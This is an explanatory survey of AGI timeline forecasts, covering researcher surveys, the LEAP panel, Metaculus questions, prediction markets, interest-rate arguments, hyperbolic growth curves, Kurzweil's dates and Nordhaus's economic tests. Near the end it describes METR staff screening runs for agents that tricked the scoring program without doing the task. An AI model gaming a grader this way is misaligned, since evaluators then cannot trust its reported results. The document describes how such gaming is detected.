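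AIMultiple at first misreported these results as shares of people, with 10% of participants expecting AGI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The middle figure is nearly right, because half of the respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 or earlier. The other two are wrong. The typical respondent gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, which doesn't mean that a tenth of respondents expected it by then.

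Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A straight line between those points crosses 50% after about 19 years, which would put superintelligence at roughly 2060. So the best-known survey with a 2040 date doesn't support that date for superintelligence.

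Several forecasters reached 2040 by reasoning about computer hardware. AI Impacts' catalogue lists the journalist Kevin Drum, who argued in 2013 for a date around 2040. It also lists the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who in 2015 gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. Sutton expected powerful enough hardware to come first and thought there was an even chance that the software would follow within a decade. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI was also 2040, based on a model of how much computing power such AI would need.

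The agreement between these forecasts is less impressive because people tend to put human-level AI about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. They reduced each prediction to one year, and more than a third of those years were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. When Armstrong presented the work at a conference in 2012, he gave the median of the experts' dates as 2040.

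Massive Science, an online magazine, summarised the finding as a strong tendency to predict a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made, with no significant difference between experts and the public. It also repeated the judgement that such forecasts seem "little better than random guesses".

For anyone writing between 2015 and 2025, 2040 was 15 to 25 years away. The habit of predicting AI that far ahead could therefore have produced much of the agreement on 2040 in those years without any knowledge of AI. The date could still be right, since a well-founded forecast can happen to be twenty years out. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 also falls outside that range, as it was 27 or 28 years away when their respondents gave it. A forecaster relying on the habit would by now be predicting a date in the 2040s. The forecasts of 2027 to 2030 that many people made in 2026 are too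 soon to come from this habit.

### A 2040 that governments would choose

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. In the announcement, the group calls this "Plan A" a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for society to prepare. A reader who knows the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, could easily mistake the new title for a forecast that has slipped by thirteen years.

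Plan A begins with an agreement between the United States and China to locate existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and keep them in data centres that both countries can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a shared ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause once systems are about as able as the best human minds, and use those systems to research how to make a superintelligence safe.

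The length of the delay depends on the risks of waiting as well as the risks of hurrying. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write some of Plan A, gives the reasons for not waiting fifty years. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips could build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups do the same, and there would be too many of them for inspectors to watch.

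Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it would slow the development of superintelligence, spreading it over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The 2040 date depends on a decision that governments have not made. It is also flexible within the plan. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after the safety work "for narrative flow", and that governments should let the AI systems take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

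## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and markets

Most researchers in the surveys used for the 2040 date answered only once, and few had thought hard about timelines. Other forecasts come from people who revisit the questions over months or years, or who lose money if they are wrong. In 2026, the dates by which these forecasters saw a 50% chance of AGI ranged from about 2030 to the late 2050s.

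### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and combine forecasts, began polling its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. The panel started with about 340 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also polls 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

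In each wave, panelists forecast a new set of questions and explain their answers in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. Most members therefore do not hold the panel's median view with confidence.

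An expert's field explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared its four groups of experts across many questions, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, not far above what chance would produce. Economists were no more sceptical than computer scientists. Industry experts were no more optimistic either, but only 20 of those 76 experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so this is weak evidence about opinion inside those companies.

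### An 80% chance, and a date if it happens

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged against human performance in 2025. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote in the same post has a stricter definition, under which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The dates here go with the 90th-percentile definition.)

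The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, a reader can multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

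| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. The date is approximate because the calculation assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between those years. It also combines the medians of two separate answers, although the experts who gave AGI the highest chance may also have given the earliest dates. Calculated the same way, the superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is 40%.

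This AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, the milestone in the researcher surveys, because it excludes physical work and can cost more than a person. Yet the panel's overall 50% year is about ten years after 2047, the year AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel includes many people who aren't AI researchers, which may explain some of the gap. The wording of the questions may explain more, since the institute first invited panelists to say that AGI might not arrive this century, while half of the 2023 respondents had to name a year by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

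### Forecasting what the panel will agree on

Strictly, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle the question when no instrument can measure AGI, but it also means that the panelists were forecasting other people's judgement. An expert who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than they would for the technology itself. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so a panelist who names 2050 has to imagine who would be voting.

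The institute misreported the answers to a similar question in its first report. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

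In November 2025 critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario may be almost certain that it won't get the most votes. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, so panelists who expected less had no suitable option.

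The 80% figure for AGI doesn't have this flaw, because the institute did ask for a probability there.

### Expected impact by 2040

LEAP can show whether individuals change their minds, which Grace's surveys mostly can't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

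Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. These rises are modest, but some individual forecasts changed by more than one level, with 15% of participants raising theirs by that much and 11% lowering theirs. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

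In the 2026 wave, experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater by 2040. The table above shows roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a mean and the second comes from medians, but they suggest that some panelists expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

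All of these answers predate the summer and autumn of 2026, and later events have made some of the panel's other forecasts out of date, including a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

### Metaculus and the model Ferrari

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, and they don't bet money. Most of the "AGI dates" that journalists take from the site come from two of its questions.

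The older one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, from an image of the page, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all these skills and be able to explain what it does.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria as they stood in March 2026. A single unified system must be able to:

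- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with a person and a machine and try to unmask the machine;
- control suitable robot hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, that covers many academic subjects;
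- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

An older wording, still used in a market on the site Mantic, also required at least 75% in every subject. Dropping that condition made the test slightly easier.

The median for this harder question has moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
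| 2020 | About 50 years away | – |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

Part of the delay during 2025 came from rescaling as months passed without AGI. If the early 2025 forecast gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of October, rescaling alone would have moved the median by about a year and a half, roughly half of the actual change. The rest was a real change of mind by the Metaculus forecasters, as was the move from June 2033 back to November 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026.

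Forecasts for the easier question have been more erratic. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. January 2026 passed with the question still open. The median was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 3 September 2027 in the latest figures.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence would take to follow a weakly general AI. The latest median is 28 months, and the middle half of forecasts runs from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "general" AI that can build the model car. Medians from different groups don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the "general" AI question. But it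 makes sense for superintelligence to come first if robotics is the slow part of the test, since an AI could far surpass people in thinking and still struggle to assemble small parts.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the harder definition both too strict and not strict enough. The robot requirement could delay the date well beyond the point at which AI can do remote office work or research. But none of the four criteria involves long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to replace most office workers. The review adds that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

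### Two groups of skilled forecasters

The choice of forecasters matters even when all of them have good records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk. According to Hadshar, its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried both to be accurate and to persuade one another. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters, using the Metaculus definition of AGI, gave a median 25% chance that it would arrive by about 2048.

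In 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of unusually successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The date by which it gave AGI a 25% chance was nearly twenty years earlier than the tournament superforecasters' date. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which must account for some of the difference. Samotsvety's 2023 dates were also earlier than its 2022 dates. The superforecasters knew less about AI, and their forecasts of growth in training compute soon proved wrong. Samotsvety's members had chosen to spend time on AI, probably because they already thought it important.

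The definitions may not match either. 80,000 Hours treats Samotsvety as using the Metaculus criteria, but readers who commented on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* were discussing a forecast of when AI would pass an adversarial Turing test. One objected that judges might still tell a machine from a person long after AI had transformed the economy. Another fitted a curve to the forecasters' estimates and got a 50% chance by about 2042. That date depends on the shape of the curve, which passes 100% in the 2220s and so can't be right over the long run.

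Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no set of resolved AGI forecasts against which to check these forecasters' accuracy. Their track records come from political and economic questions that resolved within months or a few years, and skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented event several decades away.

### Betting on AGI

Prediction markets let people buy a contract that pays out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. Manifold, where people trade with play money, has several AGI markets. *Forecasting AGI* describes a set with one market for each coming year, which defines AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI than the Metaculus criteria are, but whoever settles the market has to judge whether it has been met. A small market that copies the Metaculus question had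 an expected date of about 2036 in April 2026, some years later than the Metaculus median at the time. An expected date is an average, so a few very late dates can pull it well beyond the median.

Real-money markets cover narrower questions. The trade site TechBullion reported that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 at 40%, while traders on Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. The Kalshi price concerns one company, so it should be lower than the chance that any company achieves AGI. Prices for events years away are also unreliable because a trader who spots a mistake has to lock up money for years to profit from it.

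### What low interest rates imply

The market for government bonds is far larger, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that it contains a forecast of AI. They developed the argument into a paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If investors expected AI to bring either outcome, they would save less and lend less, and borrowers would have to pay higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). A standard equation in economics expresses this:

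$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die, *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, and real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong, in which case investors were passing up at least $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

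The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth, and uncertainty shrinks the effect a great deal. A bond is nearly worthless to its holder if, by the time it pays out, humanity is extinct or so rich that another dollar hardly matters. Investors who give such an outcome a probability *p* would pay a fraction *p* less for the bond. Its yield, the annual return from holding it to the end, then rises from *y* to *y′*, where *h* is the number of years until it pays:

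$$1+y'=(1+y)(1-p)^{-1/h}$$

Starting from a yield of 3%, the rise in percentage points would be:

| Chance of such an outcome before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 2.4 |

Low real interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely within a decade, the conclusion Chow and colleagues stress most. But they are weak evidence against a 10% chance within thirty years. Slower population growth and longer retirements also affect real rates, and either could hide a change of 0.4 percentage points.

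One objection to the equation is that only a few people may become rich. Chow and colleagues answer that bond prices mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy investors, and that growth of 30% could hardly leave everyone else out. Another objection, raised in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

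Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University that predicts the opposite. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Good news about AI moves wealth towards shareholders, and the households that set the price of safe bonds save more because they expect to consume less.

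### Bond yields when a new model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access.

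Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often chance produced changes as large. For windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, the probability was about 4% after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Another test, which shifts the yields in time but keeps the release dates fixed, gave 8%. With the 30-day windows, the probabilities rose to 13% and 15%. The effect is probably real, but 30 dates, many of them close together in 2025, can't establish it firmly.

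Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. They fell less around the other 13, and that change was not statistically significant. The median drifts later when nothing happens, so some of those 13 releases may have been merely unremarkable. Forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, gave some support for this. They suggested that even these 13 releases were mildly good news on average.

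Yields fell, whereas the interest-rate argument holds that news of faster AI progress should raise them, by raising either expected growth or the chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty). Taken at face value, the simple model implies that the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

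Economists have proposed other explanations, including Maresca's shift in wealth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute that falling yields mean lower expectations of growth. They suggest that AI may improve the American government's finances, making its bonds safer and its borrowing cheaper. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), built on an earlier version of the study and found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around open ones, whose weights anyone can download. An explanation that treats all AI progress alike can't account for that difference. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't show which explanation is right.

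Economists disagree about whether good news for AI should raise or lower bond yields, so a low yield can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why the growth that Silicon Valley expected had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

Technology companies' spending shows those expectations more clearly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital expenditure in 2025, which is forecast to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms expect high economic growth, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. The spending could prove profitable even if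 no AI meets any of the definitions on Metaculus or LEAP.

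## Dates drawn from long-run growth curves

Some forecasters fit a curve to a quantity with a long record, such as world population, economic output or the price of computing, and extend it to get a date, without using anyone's opinion of AI. One of the earliest dates produced this way, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### Why some curves reach infinity

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year never becomes infinite. At 3% a year it doubles about every 23 years for as long as the growth lasts. The outcome is different if the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. Let *y* be the quantity and suppose that

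$$\frac{dy}{dt}=a\,y^{1+b}$$

Dividing both sides by *y* gives a growth rate of *ay^b*. If *b* is zero the rate is constant, and if *b* is above zero the rate rises with size. Collecting the *y* terms on one side and integrating from today's value, *y₀*, gives

$$y_0^{-b}-y^{-b}=a\,b\,t$$

As *y* grows without limit, *y^(−b)* shrinks to zero. So *y* reaches infinity when *abt* equals *y₀^(−b)*. Today's growth rate is *g* = *ay₀^b*, and the waiting time is therefore

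$$t^*=\frac{1}{a\,b\,y_0^{\,b}}=\frac{1}{b\,g}$$

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where the curve becomes infinite a singularity. With *b* = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Good's self-improving machine has the same property if each redesign takes half as long as the last.

Here are the results for a quantity that grows at 3% a year today:

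| *b* | Time to the first doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | Never |
| 0.25 | 21 years | 133 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 67 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 33 years |

These curves have such similar first doublings that they are hard to distinguish with a couple of decades of noisy data, but their dates differ by a century. Estimating *b* requires a much longer record, so people who use this method rely on data going back thousands of years.

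### The population curve and 13 November 2026

In most species, a larger population means more competition for food and space, so growth slows. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit to be

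$$N(t)=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a *b* of about 1.01. On this curve, population was growing at 1.5% a year in 1960, and 1/(*bg*) gives the remaining 67 years. The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so choosing a Friday the 13th was a joke. That day was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung.

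The curve fit the estimates well, with a typical gap of 7%, and von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 30 years. The forecast also did well at first. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. In an abstract for a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts the actual population ahead of the curve as late as 1994.

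World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve implied only 1.7%, and this burst of growth put population ahead of the curve. The curve's growth rate passed 2.1% around 1980 and kept climbing, while the actual rate fell by half. Population dropped below the curve in the mid-1990s. For November 2025, a year before the predicted date of November 2026, the curve gave 179 billion people. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, and the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

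The equation failed because *b* did not stay constant. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), better medicine, sanitation and food had sped up growth by keeping more children alive, and once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer. The economist Javier Birchenall, cited in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. Von Foerster and colleagues had pointed out that halving the birth rate would stop the growth, and the birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

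Some forecasts of AI also used the population curve. AI Impacts lists a 1993 argument by a writer named Eder for a Singularity in 2035, based partly on hyperbolic population growth and partly on computer hardware. Eder made this argument around the time population stopped following the curve.

### World output and the date 2047

Economic output might be a better quantity to extrapolate than population, because richer societies can pay for more research even if they have fewer children. David Roodman, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extrapolated output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on perhaps $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

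Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation so that the model could produce events like the Black Death. Output went to infinity in almost every simulated future. The median year in which this happened was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

The result has some support in economic theory. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

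Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on it. This keeps growth steady but doesn't explain why technology improves. Paul Romer and others later built models in which technology depends on investment. How seriously to take Roodman's curve depends mainly on whether output feeds back into technology this strongly.

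The recent record suggests a weaker effect. When Roodman tested the model by predicting each point from earlier data, growth was surprisingly high in the nineteenth century and lower than predicted at all four points since 1990. Roodman's figures for a simpler version of the curve, without random shocks, can be used to estimate the gap. Output on that curve is $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. This 61-fold rise while the remaining time shrinks tenfold means that *b* is about 0.56, and the curve's growth rate in 2019 is about 6.4%. World output actually grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

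Putting the actual growth rate into 1/(*bg*) gives 48 years from 2019, so the date moves from 2047 to about 2067. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly argued that slow periods tend to persist and that the present one should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years. The 16-year margin doesn't cover this possibility, because it allows for random events and imprecise estimates but not for a wrong equation.

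Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, if only because new technology takes time to spread. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could grow explosively again, most plausibly through AI, or could shrink. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, May 2026) keeps the median of 2047 and contrasts it with the more usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

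The 2023 survey of AI researchers also gave a date of 2047, but the match is a coincidence and shouldn't increase confidence in either forecast. Roodman's curve contains no information about AI, and the survey's date depends heavily on the wording of its question.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys, which has been roughly exponential for decades. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns and expects it to continue. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, a reposted review of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Quiggin (2026) identifies Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the argument.

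An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a particular date, so Kurzweil's dates come from thresholds he chose. In the 2005 book he estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 of hardware to reach that level around 2020 and the software to catch up by 2029. He dated the Singularity to 2045, the year he expected people to create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

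The dates are sensitive to how fast computing power per dollar doubles. If it doubles every year, it grows 65,000-fold in the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045, but if it doubles every two years, the same growth takes until 2061. Choosing a threshold a thousand times higher or lower moves the date by only ten years with yearly doubling and twenty with two-year doubling, which makes this kind of forecast less fragile than a hyperbolic one. Its weak point is the assumption that software will keep up. Later forecasters have tried to deal with this by estimating the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run one.

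Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The event predicted for 2029 is less fixed. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, first describes 2029 as the year an AI passes the Turing test, then moves on to a much harder standard, AGI that can do any job better and faster than people. In the same article, Kurzweil recalls that when he first gave the date in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference thought it would take a hundred years. The latest Metaculus median for its harder AGI question is November 2030, only a year or so after Kurzweil's date.

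Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, objected to the 2045 date in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. He accepted that hardware would improve but thought that brain science and AI software would not keep pace. Scientists who study a complex system tend to find that each advance uncovers more to explain, so progress slows at the point where Kurzweil's forecast requires it to speed up. Allen called this slowdown the complexity brake.

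Kurzweil replied that Allen had overestimated how much there is to discover, because the genome contains too little information for the brain's basic design to be as complicated as its trillions of connections make it look. He added that algorithms, like hardware, had improved exponentially, in some cases by more. The reply about algorithms is stronger, since a short genome doesn't make the brain easy to understand. A compact set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse. Companies built today's language models by training large networks on text, without first working out how the brain handles language. This weakens Allen's argument from brain science, but it also means Kurzweil's date doesn't depend on the detailed study of the brain that he expected, in his 2005 book, to supply the software.

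### Nordhaus's tests

If explosive growth is a few decades away, economic statistics might already show signs of it. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined an economic singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth rise ever faster.

In the simulation that Robin Hanson describes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, machines gradually replace labour. Technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is 1.25. An elasticity above 1 means that when machines get cheaper, companies spend a larger share of their money on them. At 1.25, a 10% rise in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by about 2%. If capital starts with a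 third of all income, improvements in technology alone take about 35 years to raise its share to half. Growth speeds up as labour becomes less of a bottleneck, though this curve, unlike von Foerster's, never reaches infinity.

Nordhaus derived several tests from this model. The table compares his results, as summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post, with those of *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker that launched in June 2026 and repeats some of the tests with newer data.

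| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information capital becomes dominant | Rising, but more than a century away | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly falling | Not used |
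| Capital becomes very cheap | Falling slowly, apart from computers | Not used |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Not used |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", but one of his negative results now looks weaker. Stanford Digital Economy Lab left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio could rise if companies build many data centres before automation raises output much, but it should fall once machines can make more machines, because each unit of capital should then produce more.

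The Stanford tracker has twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Even this mixed result probably overstates the evidence. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of the range predicted by the lab's statistical model, so two or three of the twelve should pass by chance. The model also assumes that earlier trends stopped in 2010, so an indicator that kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets, as continuing their historical trends.

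Economists disagree most about productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson saw this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from a Washington think tank, compares the rise to 2009, when productivity went up because companies were cutting labour faster than output. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output grew faster. The lab's own tracker rated both labour productivity and output growth as neutral in July, which supports the more cautious reading for now.

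These tests can't rule out an early date for AGI because they measure economic effects, which may come long after the capability exists.

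## Measurements of AI capability and of AI's help with AI research

Some researchers test AI systems directly instead of looking for their effects in economic statistics. The best-known results come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and in 2026 it also tried to measure how much AI speeds up the development of new AI.

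### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The suite METR used until May 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to train a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

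METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with the same instructions. Staff look through the runs for cases in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work. For each AI they fit a logistic curve:

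$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

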